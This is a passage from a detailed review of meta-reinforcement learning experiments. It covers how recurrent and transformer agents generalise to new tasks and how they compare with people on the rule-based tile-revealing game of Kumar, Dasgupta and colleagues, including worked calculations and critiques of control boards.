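Wang, King and colleagues found no sign that the transformer agent used the hidden structure. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last trial than in the first because it had inferred their effects by then, but the agent used as many in both. Its own actions had revealed enough to narrow down the chemistry, but it didn't use this information. A model that left out the pairing of potions also fitted the agent's choices better than one that included it. The researchers didn't repeat this analysis for the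 LSTM agent, so the evidence that it didn't use the structure is its low score.

The transformer scored close to the ideal observer in the symbolic version when its input included the true chemistry. Giving it a list of the chemistries still possible also raised its score greatly. When it also had to predict during training how many stones of each appearance and potions of each colour were present, it came close to the ideal observer without any extra input at test time. The network could therefore represent a good strategy, but training on reward alone hadn't found it. Duan and colleagues' imitation experiment on 50-armed bandits suggested the same for a recurrent network.

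Alchemy doesn't yet provide a measured comparison of agents with people. Wang, King and colleagues mention only informal tests, in which motivated players with enough practice reached high scores.

### New parameter values

Wang and colleagues trained networks on four families of linked bandits, whose two payoff probabilities add up to 1, and tested every network on every family. The probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9 in the easy family, 0.25 and 0.75 in the medium family, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the hard family. In the fourth, one probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Networks trained on easy or medium bandits did about as well on hard ones as networks trained on hard bandits, or slightly better. They also did well on the uniform family. Networks trained on hard bandits transferred relatively poorly.

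Wang and colleagues took this as evidence of some generalisation beyond the training distribution. However, the best way to play is the same in all four families. Let

$$n=(\text{successes on arm 1}+\text{failures on arm 2})-(\text{failures on arm 1}+\text{successes on arm 2}).$$

The optimal player pulls arm 1 when $n$ is positive and arm 2 when $n$ is negative, however far apart the two probabilities are. A network that treats a hard bandit as a medium one will overestimate the probability that its chosen arm is better, but it will pull the same arms. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the network detected the new values. The networks trained on hard bandits also must not have fully learned the best policy, or they would have played it at every difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the hard problem may be the reason.

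New values are a stricter test when they call for different behaviour. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test when comparing their method, MetaBFM, with an off-policy variant of RL², which can learn from stored experience. They don't say that this variant is recurrent, and MetaBFM uses a transformer, so the results are evidence about learned adaptation in general more than about recurrent networks. MetaBFM combines ordinary meta-training with practice at many behaviours that earn no reward from the task. At test time it can either respond to rewards as a meta-trained agent does, or fit a simple model to the rewards it observes and choose the behaviour that rates highest under that model.

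In one experiment, the agent moves across a plane towards a hidden goal while a hidden wind pushes it off course. Training included every wind direction but no goals in the upper-left quarter. On new tasks with goals in the other three quarters, the RL² variant did slightly better than MetaBFM. With goals in the excluded quarter, it did much worse than MetaBFM's reward-fitting mode, which kept improving for more than 20 attempts, although training allowed only three per task. The theory in the previous section predicts the RL² variant's failure, since searching the excluded quarter never led to a goal during training.

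### New combinations of familiar parts

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested an LSTM on new networks of cause and effect. Each network had five ordered variables. The link from each variable to each later one had a weight of −1, 0 or +1, and a variable's value was the weighted sum of its causes plus a little noise. The ten possible links give $3^{10}=59{,}049$ networks. The test used 408 of them, and training excluded these and any network that differed from one of them only in how its variables were labelled.

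Each episode had five steps. In the version of the task with interventions, the agent spent the first four setting variables of its choice to +5 and observing the others. One variable that had no causes was always hidden. On the last step, the environment set one of the four visible variables to −5 and identified it to the agent. The agent then chose a visible variable and received that variable's value as the reward.

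Average scores can distinguish some strategies. A random choice scores −1.25 on average, because one of the four variables is at −5 and the others average 0. Avoiding that variable scores 0 on average. To score higher, the agent has to use what it learned in the first four steps. Dasgupta and colleagues changed +5 to −5 for the final step so that the agent couldn't simply repeat the results it had seen.

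The trained agents reportedly chose informative interventions, drew causal conclusions from passive observation and answered questions about what would have happened under a different intervention. Because the test used causal networks held out of training, the agents could not have memorised a solution for each one. They may still have interpolated between networks they had seen, since fewer than 1% of all networks were held out and most test networks differed from a training network by only one link.

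The version with interventions also allows a shortcut. All effects are linear, so setting a variable to −5 reverses the average results of setting it to +5. An agent could set each visible variable to +5 once and remember the results. When the final test sets one of them to −5, the agent could choose whichever variable came out lowest when that one was at +5. It would play almost perfectly without working out which variables affect which. Dasgupta and colleagues also tested non-linear effects, for which this reversal need not hold.

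Their experiment on passive observation is harder to explain away. Some agents there could choose a variable and see the others as they would be if it happened to equal +5, without anyone having set it. This matters because an observed value also carries information about its causes. In an invented example, a hidden variable H lowers B and C and raises D and E, B lowers C, and D raises E, all with weights of −1 or +1. These are the average values when B is −5:

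| Variable | B set to −5 | B observed at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| H (hidden) | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 |
| D | 0 | 2.5 |
| E | 0 | 5 |

If someone sets B to −5, H is unaffected and C is the best choice. If B is instead observed at −5, H is probably high, which makes E look best. An agent that learned only correlations, or reversed the signs of its observations, would choose E in the final step and earn nothing on average. In a test network illustrated by Dasgupta and colleagues, the best possible correlation-based player makes this kind of mistake, while the trained agent makes the correct causal choice. To do this, the agent must treat setting and observing differently, but its behaviour doesn't show how it stores the distinction.

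Transfer to new combinations also depends on the range of combinations in training. Grigsby and colleagues varied that range in a grid where a hidden map scrambles the positions the agent observes and a hidden set of values determines the reward for each square. The RL² variant did better on new tasks when they trained it on more maps or more sets of values, but its scores on new tasks reached its training scores only when both the maps and the values were diverse. A poor score can therefore be due to a narrow training set, and a fair comparison requires training the agents on the same tasks.

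### New kinds of task

Grigsby and colleagues also trained agents to control simulated two-legged walkers with 10,000 different bodies, rewarding only forward walking. They then tested the agents on new bodies, with rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. The RL² variant failed to adapt to these new rewards. MetaBFM's reward-fitting mode kept improving over many attempts, although it was clearly worse than the RL² variant at ordinary walking.

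As with the simulated ant in the previous section, the agent may not have recognised what the task required, or it may have lacked the leg movements to do it. The walker experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because MetaBFM has the advantage of both practising other movements during training and fitting the new reward explicitly.

An experiment on Meta-World comes closer to separating them. Meta-World is a collection of 50 families of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button. Its ML45 test uses 45 families for training and the other five for testing. Grigsby and colleagues changed the reward in all 50 so that the arm only had to reach a hidden point. They chose points that MetaBFM had already reached while exploring, so it could make the necessary movements. The reward-fitting mode kept improving well beyond the two attempts per task used in training.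 Performance stayed near chance in the mode that responds to rewards as a meta-trained agent does.

Part of the problem therefore seems to be that the network fails to interpret an unfamiliar reward. The evidence is limited, since this was a single training run and the network may have had trouble using its exploratory movements in the other mode.

The standard ML45 test was harder still. MetaBFM did about as well as the RL² variant on the 45 training families, but its success rate on the five held-out families was close to zero in both modes. Grigsby and colleagues report no score for the RL² variant on the held-out families, so the two methods can't be compared there. The results do show that a 2026 method that handles new goals and some new rewards can still fail on new manipulation skills.

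### Are recurrent agents strong baselines?

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov argued in 2022 that recurrent agents could be strong competitors if set up well. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found the evidence for this inconclusive in meta-reinforcement learning. The 2022 study compared recurrent agents with only one method designed for meta-reinforcement learning, and gave the recurrent agents extra tuning. Even so, on four simulated locomotion problems, the recurrent agents did better than that method on one, about the same on another and clearly worse on two.

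Beck and colleagues compared recurrent agents with task-inference methods, which train part of the network explicitly to identify the task. They gave every method the same tuning budget of five learning rates, with three training runs for each rate. A plain recurrent agent equivalent to RL² did poorly on the locomotion problems, but a recurrent agent with a hypernetwork achieved the best results overall. The recurrent part of this agent reads the history, and the hypernetwork uses the result to generate the weights of a small policy network, which chooses the action from the current observation. As in RL², the weights learned in meta-training stay fixed at test time.

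The recurrent hypernetwork had the highest final return in all three grid-world problems. It led by a wide margin in two locomotion problems where the required direction varied, and narrowly in one where the required speed varied. It fell slightly short of the best return on a walker whose body and physics varied in 65 ways. It also matched a more complicated method on Meta-World's ML10 test, which has ten training families and five test families. Beck and colleagues were arguing for this design, but they hadn't invented it, and they left untuned settings at values that favoured its rivals.

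They also tried a smaller change that gave the plain agent's policy direct access to the current observation, which it had otherwise received only through the recurrent memory. This improved results, though the hypernetwork was still better on most problems. A low score for RL² may therefore come from how the memory connects to the policy, rather than from recurrence itself.

A comparison from 2026 shows how little a weak baseline can reveal. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested RL² and other agents against their own method, ReMAP, on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. It had to reach a position up to 10 metres ahead or behind, or run at 1 to 3 metres per second in either direction. The test targets were new samples from the training ranges. These are the mean squared errors over a whole run, with the error of a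 robot that never moves added for comparison:

| Task | RL² | ReMAP | A robot that stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 41.35 | 2.16 | 33.3 |
| Matching a speed | 4.26 | 0.34 | 4.33 |

If the test draws targets evenly from the stated ranges, as the last column assumes, RL² did worse than standing still at reaching positions and hardly better at matching speeds. A network that scores this low has probably not learned the training tasks either, so its score is little evidence of whether it generalises. Checking whether it learned them would require its score on the training tasks.

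ReMAP also received more information than RL². Meng and colleagues trained it with labels for the four types of task, and the formula that sets its goals during the test includes a target value. If that is the true target, ReMAP was given a value that RL² had to infer from rewards.

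## A controlled comparison with people: the tile-revealing experiment

Scores on new tasks rarely show whether a network has learned the rule behind them, and they can be compared with people's scores only if people play the same tasks. To address both problems, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Compositional Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, had people and recurrent agents play the same small game on two sets of boards. A few rules generated the first set. The second set had similar statistics but did not come from the rules. Players who use the rules should do worse on the second set, while those who use statistical patterns should do little or no worse.

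Kumar and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2021, a machine learning conference, with "structured" instead of "compositional" in the title. Both words describe tasks that come from a short explicit rule.

### The game and its rules

The board has 7×7 tiles, all white except one red tile. Clicking a white tile reveals whether it is red or blue. The game ends when the player has revealed every red tile, and the aim is to reveal as few blue tiles as possible. Each arrangement of red tiles is one task.

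The rules come from research on how people discover structure. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, give the examples of Linnaeus, who recognised that species form a hierarchy, and Mendeleev, who recognised a periodic structure in the chemical elements. They modelled this kind of discovery with a grammar, a small set of rules that builds a structure by adding one piece after another. Kumar and colleagues adapted the idea to the board and used three structures, each equally likely:

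- A chain grows along one line. In everyday life, chains describe things such as the political spectrum from left to right.
- A tree adds two red tiles at a time, at right angles to each other. Each later step grows from one of the two tiles just added, and a tree never contains a 2×2 block of red. Trees describe hierarchies, such as the descent of species.
- A loop starts with a 2×2 block of red that includes the start tile, then adds further blocks, each sharing one edge with the block before. Loops describe cycles, such as the four seasons.

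The red tile that players see at the beginning is the start tile, from which the structure grew. After each step, the structure was equally likely to stop or keep growing.

The game requires much less memory than a bandit task. Every revealed tile stays visible, so the only useful fact a player could forget is which red tile was the start tile. Players therefore differ mainly in what they infer from the board.

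The agent received +1 for a red tile, −1 for a blue tile, +10 for the last red tile and −2 for choosing a tile it had already revealed. The discount factor was 0.9, so clicking a blue or already revealed tile also reduced the value of later rewards by delaying them. If the last red tile is five steps away, the bonus has a discounted value of $10\times0.9^5\approx5.9$ points. One wasted click lowers that to 5.3, in addition to the direct penalty.

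### One board worked out by hand

The following example is an original calculation, not one from the paper. It simplifies the game to structures that stop after a single step, with the start tile far enough from the edges for every structure to fit. A chain has one red tile on each side of the start tile, either horizontally or vertically. A tree has two red neighbours at right angles, such as the tiles to the right of the start tile and above it. A loop adds the diagonal tile between those two neighbours, which completes a two-by-two block. All orientations are equally likely.

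Suppose the player clicks the tile to the right of the start tile and it turns red. Chains, trees and loops each make this tile red half the time, so all three are still equally likely. A chain would have its other red tile on the left. A tree or a loop would have a red tile either above or below the start tile, with equal probability. The probability that the upper tile is red is therefore

$$\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13.$$

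The same is true of the lower tile. The left tile is red only if the structure is a chain, which also has probability 1/3.

Suppose the player clicks the upper tile and it turns red too. The structure can't be a chain. No one-step structure makes three of the start tile's neighbours red, so the left and lower tiles must be blue. The structure could still be a tree or a loop. These are equally likely, so the diagonal tile is red with probability 1/2.

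Compare this with a player who knows only that red tiles tend to be next to each other. This player picks one of the revealed red tiles at random, then clicks one of its unrevealed neighbours at random. The last column gives the probability of each choice for the next click:

| Tile | Probability of red when the start and right tiles are red | Probability of red when the upper tile is also red | Probability that the adjacency player clicks it next |
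|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1/3 | already revealed | – |
| Left | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Lower | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Upper-right diagonal | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| Lower-right diagonal | 1/6 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Three tiles further out | 0 | 0 | 1/3 in total |

Two-ninths of the time, the adjacency player clicks the only tile that could still be red. Otherwise, it clicks a tile that the rules exclude.

The probability of 1/2 for the diagonal tile holds only until the player sees whether the game is over. If the structure is a tree, the upper tile was the last red one and the game ends. If the game continues, the structure is a loop and the diagonal tile must be red. This clue is weaker on the real boards, because structures can keep growing.

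Over a whole game, a player who knows the rules makes about half as many mistakes as the adjacency player. Exactly two of the start tile's four neighbours are red, so a player who knows this can click only those neighbours until both red ones appear, then click the diagonal tile if the game continues. Each of the two blue neighbours has a 2/3 chance of being clicked before the second red one, so this player reveals 4/3 blue tiles on average, compared with about 2.8 for the adjacency player.

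However, a player could achieve the lower figure without knowing any rules. Someone who had recorded thousands of finished boards could look up those with the same three red tiles and find that the diagonal tile was red in half of them and the left tile in none. These frequencies result from the rules, so a player using them would make the same clicks and get the same score as one who knew the rules.

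### Making boards without the rules

Kumar and colleagues needed control boards that kept the statistics of the rule-generated boards without following the rules. They made them with a separate neural network, which never played the game:

1. Take a rule-generated board, hide one tile at random, and train the network to reproduce the whole board, including the hidden tile. The network had three layers of 49 units and went through all possible rule-generated boards 10,000 times, reaching an accuracy of about 99%.
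2. Make a new board by colouring each tile red or blue at random, with equal probability.
3. Hide one tile of the new board and let the network estimate the probability that it is red, given the other 48. Recolour the tile at random with that probability, so that an estimate of 0.9 makes it red nine times out of ten.
4. Do the same for every other tile, in random order. This completes one sweep.
5. Carry out 20 sweeps and keep the final board.
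6. Go back to step 2 for the next board.

The training in step 1 resembles the way some language models learn, by filling in a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Steps 2 to 5 are a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing examples from a distribution too large to handle directly. A 7×7 board has $2^{49}$ possible colourings, or about 563 trillion, which is too many to list with their probabilities, but Gibbs sampling needs only the probability of one tile given the others. After enough sweeps, boards appear about as often as these one-tile probabilities imply, whatever the random starting board was.

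Each control board takes 20 × 49 = 980 recolourings. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), which reports a larger repeat with eight rules, justifies this number with a mathematical result on random walks. The result suggests that far fewer steps would be enough for 49 tiles, but it is only a rough guide here because it applies to a simpler walk in which the tiles don't influence one another.

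The control boards differ from the rule-generated ones because the network only approximates the rules. It predicts single tiles well but has no procedure for growing a chain or a tree. Recolouring one tile at a time can therefore create a pattern that looks plausible in each small area but that no sequence of grammar steps could produce. Some control boards happen to fit the rules anyway.

Kumar and colleagues then compared the two sets of boards on three statistics. Let $s_i$ be +1 if tile $i$ is red and −1 if it is blue. The first two statistics are

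$$M_0=\sum_i s_i,\qquad M_1=\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} s_i s_j .$$

$M_0$ is the number of red tiles minus the number of blue tiles. $M_1$ is the number of horizontally or vertically neighbouring pairs with the same colour minus the number with different colours. The third statistic does the same for groups of three, made up of a tile, its neighbour and that neighbour's neighbour. The two sets did not differ significantly on any of the three statistics.

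On a board with three red tiles in a row, away from the edges, $M_0$ is 3 − 46 = −43. Of the 84 neighbouring pairs, 8 have different colours, so $M_1$ is 76 − 8 = 68. If the three red tiles are scattered so that none of them touch, 12 pairs differ and $M_1$ falls to 60. But if the row bends at a right angle, the first two statistics stay the same, although the chain has become a tree. These statistics can therefore check that the control boards have the right amount of red and the right amount of clustering, but any closer match in shape has to come from the network that filled in the tiles.

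### The players

Kumar and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned 25 to the rule-generated boards and 25 to the controls. Each person played 24 boards in random order, with no training beforehand. Participants received $1.50 and could see a score based on rewards like the agent's, but the score didn't affect their pay. They had to find every red tile before moving on to the next board, so avoiding blue tiles let them finish sooner.

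The agent was a standard RL² network. It took the whole board as input and passed it through two fully connected layers of 49 units each, then through 120 LSTM units. Kumar and colleagues trained agents on a million episodes with the advantage actor-critic method, using separate agents for the rule-generated boards and the controls. They tuned the training settings separately for each type of board, using validation boards, and then tested the agents on boards not used in training. People played the same test boards.

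An agent therefore practised on more than 40,000 times as many boards as a participant saw in total. This difference was deliberate, because Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether meta-training could give an agent a tendency to use rules, and they assumed that people already had one from experience outside the experiment. They did not investigate how people acquire it.

### People did better when the rules applied

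The main measure was the number of blue tiles a player revealed before finding all the red ones. People revealed fewer on rule-generated boards than on controls (p < 0.0001, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the two sets were equally hard). They played fairly well from the first boards, which suggests that they arrived with useful expectations. They also improved over the 24 boards in both groups, and improved more on the rule-generated boards (p = 0.0006).

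These two results compare different groups of people. Kumar and colleagues also compared boards within the control group, separating those that happened to fit the rules from those that didn't. People did significantly better on the boards that fitted (p < 0.0001). Since the same 25 participants played both kinds, a difference in ability between groups can't explain this result. The boards that fitted the rules may still have been easier in some other way, for instance because their red tiles were more compact.

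### The first agent did better on the controls

The agents played new rule-generated boards reasonably well, which usually counts as success in meta-learning. But they revealed fewer blue tiles on the control boards than on the rule-generated ones (p < 0.0001), the opposite of the pattern in people. If one set had simply been harder for everyone, people and agents would both have done worse on it, so some difference between the boards helped one group and hindered the other.

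Kumar and colleagues looked for the cause in the order of successes within a board. A player who uses the rules has to guess at first, then recognises the structure and follows it. In the worked example, such a player finds red with probability 1/2 on the first click and, if that succeeds, 1/3 on the second. If the second click also reveals an upper or lower red tile and the game continues, the next click is certain to succeed. The success rate, the share of clicks that reveal a red tile, should therefore rise as the board fills in. To test this, Kumar and colleagues split each game into two halves and compared the rates:

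| Player | Rule-generated boards | Control boards |
|---|---|---|
| People | Higher in the second half | No higher in the second half |
| First agent | Lower in the second half | Higher in the second half |

The rise for people on rule-generated boards was significant (p < 0.0001), and people and agents also differed on the controls (p = 0.0014). On the rule-generated boards, the agent did worse in the second half of the game, even though every game ends on a red tile, which slightly favours the second half for any player.

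One board in the paper, whose red tiles form a chain, illustrates the difference. By the fifth step, people have worked out the pattern and click only along the chain from then on. The agents keep choosing tiles off to the side, which turn out to be blue. They seem to treat a line of red tiles as making other tiles in that line more likely to be red, without ruling out red tiles elsewhere.

These results are good evidence that the agent wasn't following the grammar, but weaker evidence about what it did instead. An agent that had learned the statistics of the boards well should have played both sets well. The first agent did better on the control boards than on the rule-generated ones, but people outperformed it on both (p < 0.0001 for each).

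### A test against the nearest-neighbour heuristic

Kumar and colleagues considered two reasons why people did better than the agents even on the control boards. First, some control boards fit the rules, so people could use the rules there. Second, people might come to the game expecting red tiles to be close together. Because this is true of both sets of boards, the expectation could explain why people were ahead overall, but not why people and agents did better on opposite sets.

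To measure its importance, they used the adjacency player from the worked example. They ran this nearest-neighbour heuristic 1,000 times on each test board and scored people and agents relative to it:

$$z=\frac{B-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}$$

$B$ is the number of blue tiles the person or agent revealed on a board, $\mu_h$ is the heuristic's average on the same board, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its results. For example, if the heuristic reveals 8 blue tiles on average with a standard deviation of 2, a player who reveals 5 has a score of −1.5. Negative scores are better. The score also adjusts for difficulty, since a board that is hard for everyone raises $\mu_h$ too.

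People did better than the heuristic, but the first agent did worse, even after a million episodes. The heuristic involves no learning and uses only one fact about the boards.

This is less surprising given how the agent received the board. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every input, and nothing in the design marks two tiles as neighbours. If someone rearranged the 49 tiles in the same way on every board and relabelled the agent's actions to match, the task would be just as hard for the agent to learn, but a person would no longer see chains or loops. People could see which tiles were next to each other, whereas the agent had to discover this from rewards alone.

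### The convolutional agent

Kumar and colleagues therefore built a second agent, replacing the first fully connected layer with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights to each patch of the board. The agent processes neighbouring tiles together from the start, so what it learns about a pattern in one corner also applies in the others. The change affects only the agent's meta-inductive bias, making some solutions easier to find than others. It adds no new capabilities, because a fully connected layer could in principle learn the same weights.

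The convolutional agent did better than the nearest-neighbour heuristic. It also did better than people on the control boards, who had done better than the first agent, but people still did better on the rule-generated boards. Both differences between people and the convolutional agent were significant (p < 0.0001).

The convolutional agent is therefore essential to the strongest version of the result. Kumar and colleagues use the term "double dissociation" in their conference abstract for the finding that people do better on rule-generated tasks and agents do better on controls. The term can refer to two different results:

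- Each kind of player does better on a different set of boards. The first agent is enough to establish this.
- Each kind of player beats the other on one set. This is a full crossover, and only the convolutional agent produces it.

The convolutional agent beat people on the control boards, so, at least for these boards, its disadvantage on the rule-generated ones can't be due to poor learning in general. The first agent's results left that explanation open, because it might have failed to learn even the basic layout of the board. Kumar and colleagues conclude that people did better on the rule-generated boards because they tend to represent and use rules, a tendency the agents did not acquire even though they trained on tasks generated by the rules.

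Each person saw only 24 boards, whereas the agent had practised on a million, which may partly explain its lead on the control boards. A neural network also generated those boards, so they may suit other networks for reasons unrelated to the missing rules. The agent had the same practice advantage on the rule-generated boards, so practice can't explain why people did better there. This makes people's lead more informative than the agent's.

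In the second agent, a change to one layer removed the disadvantage on the controls but not on the rule-generated boards, so knowing which tiles are neighbours was not enough for the agent to use the rules as well as people did. Kumar and colleagues argue that standard meta-learners cannot easily acquire people's tendency to use such rules. That is a broad claim to base on two versions of one recurrent network, both trained with the same algorithm on a single game. The researchers suggest trying networks that represent relations as graphs, or systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules.

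## The larger repeat with eight rules, and the objections

The first tile experiment used one mixture of three rules and two versions of the same recurrent agent. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues published a larger repeat with eight rules, 800 people and four kinds of network. On average, as in the first experiment, people did better on rule-generated boards than on matched controls, and agents did better on the controls. This pattern did not hold for several rules, and the most serious doubts about the result concern the control boards.

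### Eight rules, tested one at a time

The game was the same, but each of the eight rules now had its own boards and its own controls, which made 16 sets. Fifty people played each set. Each person was told that the game was about revealing two-dimensional patterns on a grid, then played 24 boards in about ten minutes. Kumar and colleagues preregistered the human experiments and excluded their pilot data.

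The copy, symmetry, rectangle and connected rules draw on *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proposed patterns that are hard for the simplest neural networks to learn. The other four rules describe more general structures.

The main agent was an RL² network with a convolutional layer, like the second agent in the first experiment. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of the 16 sets for two million episodes, after trying up to 600 combinations of training settings per set. They again scored every player relative to the nearest-neighbour heuristic.

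The table gives the results for all eight rules together. The last column is an added calculation of the effect size, $d=t\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of scores in the two groups. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

| Comparison | Better result | t | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on the two kinds of board | Rule-generated boards | 13.8 | < 0.001 | 0.98 |
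| Agents on the two kinds of board | Controls | 4.9 | < 0.001 | 0.63 |
| People and agents on rule-generated boards | People | 13.2 | < 0.001 | 1.37 |
| People and agents on controls | Agents, by a small margin | 1.0 | 0.341 | 0.10 |

The last row weakens the claim of a double dissociation. People and agents did better on opposite kinds of board, but the agents' overall lead over people on the controls was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that networks did significantly better than people on the controls, which is true for seven of the rules separately but not for all eight together.

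### Where the pattern breaks

A supplementary table in the preprint by Kumar and colleagues gives the tests for each rule. The last two columns below show which boards each player did better on:

| Rule | Arrangement of red tiles | People | LSTM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A random 3×3 pattern in two separate places | Rule-generated | Controls |
| Symmetry | A shape mirrored across a horizontal or vertical line | No significant difference | Controls |
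| Rectangle | A rectangle of any size | Rule-generated | Rule-generated |
| Connected | A closed loop around a small blue shape | Rule-generated | Controls |
| Tree | Branches at right angles, as in the first experiment | Rule-generated | No significant difference |
| Pyramid | Rows that narrow to a single tile, in any of four orientations | Rule-generated | Controls |
| Cross | Two lines that cross at right angles, upright or diagonal | Rule-generated | Rule-generated |
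| Zigzag | Straight segments in alternating directions | Rule-generated | No significant difference |

People gained nothing from the symmetry rule, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that symmetry may be hard to recognise in this game. The agent did better on the controls than on the rule-generated boards for only four rules, and it did better on the rule-generated boards for rectangle and cross. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the agent could learn some of the rules.

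For only three of the eight rules (copy, connected and pyramid), people did better on the rule-generated boards than on the controls while the agent did better on the controls. For these three rules, people also beat the agent on the rule-generated boards and the agent beat people on the controls, so the crossover is complete.

The cross rule accounts for much of the weak overall result on the controls. The agent did far worse than people on the cross controls, although it beat them on the other seven control sets. It also did far worse on the cross controls than on the rule-generated crosses. The agent may have learned about crosses, or training on the cross controls may have gone badly. The statistical tests imply 15 agent scores for each set of boards, but the methods section describes one selected model per set. It is unclear whether the scores come from 15 training runs or from one network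 playing repeatedly. If one network produced them all, a single poor training run could explain the low scores on the cross controls.

The text and the tables also disagree in two places:

- For each rule, Kumar and colleagues tested whether the gap between the two kinds of board differed between people and the agent. One passage reports a significant difference for all eight rules, while a later passage gives seven, with tree as the exception. The preprint's table has all eight, with tree the weakest (p = 0.0032), so the "seven" may be left over from an earlier analysis. For cross, the difference runs the other way, because the agent gained more from the rule than people did.
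- The text reports that people beat the agent on rule-generated boards for seven rules, all except cross. The preprint's table supports this for only five. It shows no significant difference for symmetry or cross, and a clear lead for the agent on tree.

Tree is the only one of the eight rules that also appeared in the first experiment, where it was mixed with chains and loops and players had to work out which structure they were facing. In the repeat, an agent trained only on trees never had to infer the structure, which may be why it overtook people.

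### Clicks that break the rule

Kumar and colleagues also looked at single choices. They picked rules with an especially large gap between the agent's scores on the two kinds of board. They then calculated the agent's probability of clicking each tile next on selected, partly revealed boards. Ten people per rule, who had just finished the main task, continued from the same positions.

- **Symmetry.** The agent tended to click a tile that the rule guarantees to be blue. Most people clicked a tile that had to be red, and the rest chose tiles that could still be red.
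- **Pyramid.** The agent clicked below the base, where every tile is blue. Most people filled in the base.
- **Copy.** The agent did not click near the place where the second pattern had to be. Everyone else did, and half of the people clicked a tile that was certain to be red.
- **Connected.** The agent chose a tile that would not necessarily close the loop, while everyone in the human group chose one that would.

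The symmetry and pyramid clicks are the clearest evidence, because a player who had recognised the rule would have had no reason to make them. The copy and connected clicks look like poor choices, but the descriptions don't show that the rule excluded them. Kumar and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They selected the rules for their large gaps, so these boards show how the agent goes wrong but not how often.

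### Testing rule-trained agents on the controls

In the main comparison, Kumar and colleagues trained one network on the rule-generated boards and another on the controls. The agents' better scores on the controls could therefore mean only that the controls were easier to train on. To rule this out, they took the rules with the largest differences between people and agents, trained agents only on the rule-generated boards, and tested them on both kinds. For some of these rules, the agents did at least as well on the controls. Kumar and colleagues then trained a single agent on a mixture of all eight rules. For seven of the eight, it did at least as well on the controls as on new boards made by the rule.

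This is the study's strongest result. A network normally does best on new examples of what it trained on, and these agents used the same weights on both kinds of board. If an agent had relied on the rule, it should have performed worse on boards that broke the rule, as people did. Kumar and colleagues infer that the control boards share whatever structure the agent had learned from the rule-generated boards.

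They also use the result to answer the objection that the agents were too weak to learn anything complicated. The same architecture often played the controls much better than people did, so they attribute its trouble with the rules to its inductive bias. This reply works for copy, connected and pyramid, but less well for cross, where the agent's problem was with the controls.

A second test paired every training rule with every test rule. Agents scored about equally well on copy boards whichever rule they had trained on, which is hard to explain if training on copy boards had taught them that the second pattern repeats the first. Kumar and colleagues say this may reflect the difficulty of learning the copy rule.

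### Three other architectures

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other networks, each trained for eight million episodes:

- An Episodic Planning Network is an LSTM agent with an additional memory. The memory stores recent boards and actions, and an attention layer selects from it before the LSTM chooses the next tile.
- The transformer received the 49 tiles of the current board as a sequence and compared them through several layers of attention.
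- CoRelNet, short for Compositional Relational Network, compares every tile with every other tile and bases its choice on the resulting 49×49 table of similarities.

All three did better on the controls when Kumar and colleagues pooled the rules (p < 0.001 for each). The results for individual rules, again from the preprint, were less uniform. Every difference in this table is significant:

| Rule | Episodic Planning Network | Transformer | CoRelNet |
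|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Controls | Controls | Controls |
| Symmetry | Controls | Controls | Rule-generated |
| Rectangle | Controls | Controls | Controls |
| Connected | Rule-generated | Rule-generated | Rule-generated |
| Tree | Controls | Rule-generated | Controls |
| Pyramid | Rule-generated | Controls | Controls |
| Cross | Controls | Controls | Controls |
| Zigzag | Controls | Controls | Controls |

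Copy is the only rule for which all four networks did better on the controls. Rectangle and cross, the LSTM's exceptions, were not exceptions for the other three networks. All three also did better on the rule-generated version of connected, where the LSTM did worse. The outcome in this game therefore depends on the combination of rule and network, so no rule is simply "learnable" or "unlearnable" for neural networks.

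The three additional networks are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a network that plays poorly reveals little about which strategies its architecture favours. The LSTM agent typically outscored them, although they had four times as many training episodes and the same kind of search for good settings. CoRelNet was particularly handicapped because its similarity table records which tiles match but doesn't directly identify them as red, blue or unrevealed.

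### Did a neural network make boards that suit neural networks?

As in the first experiment, the control boards may favour the agents because neural networks made the boards. Those networks closely resemble the agents, since both have to predict hidden tiles.

The copy rule makes this objection stronger. On a copy board, the rest of the board usually determines the colour of any hidden tile, because the matching tile in the other pattern is visible. A network that had learned this perfectly would always restore the hidden tile, so it could never turn a correct board into an incorrect one. Control boards that break the rule therefore depend on the board-making network's mistakes. The random starting boards, about half red, also look nothing like the training boards, so the network's first estimates are extrapolations. An agent with similar biases might expect the same patterns that these mistakes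 produce.

One cross-test fits this suspicion. An agent trained on the zigzag controls did well on the controls for all the other rules. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the zigzag controls have statistics that help with the rest. Alternatively, the board-making networks, which all had the same design, may have left similar traces on every set.

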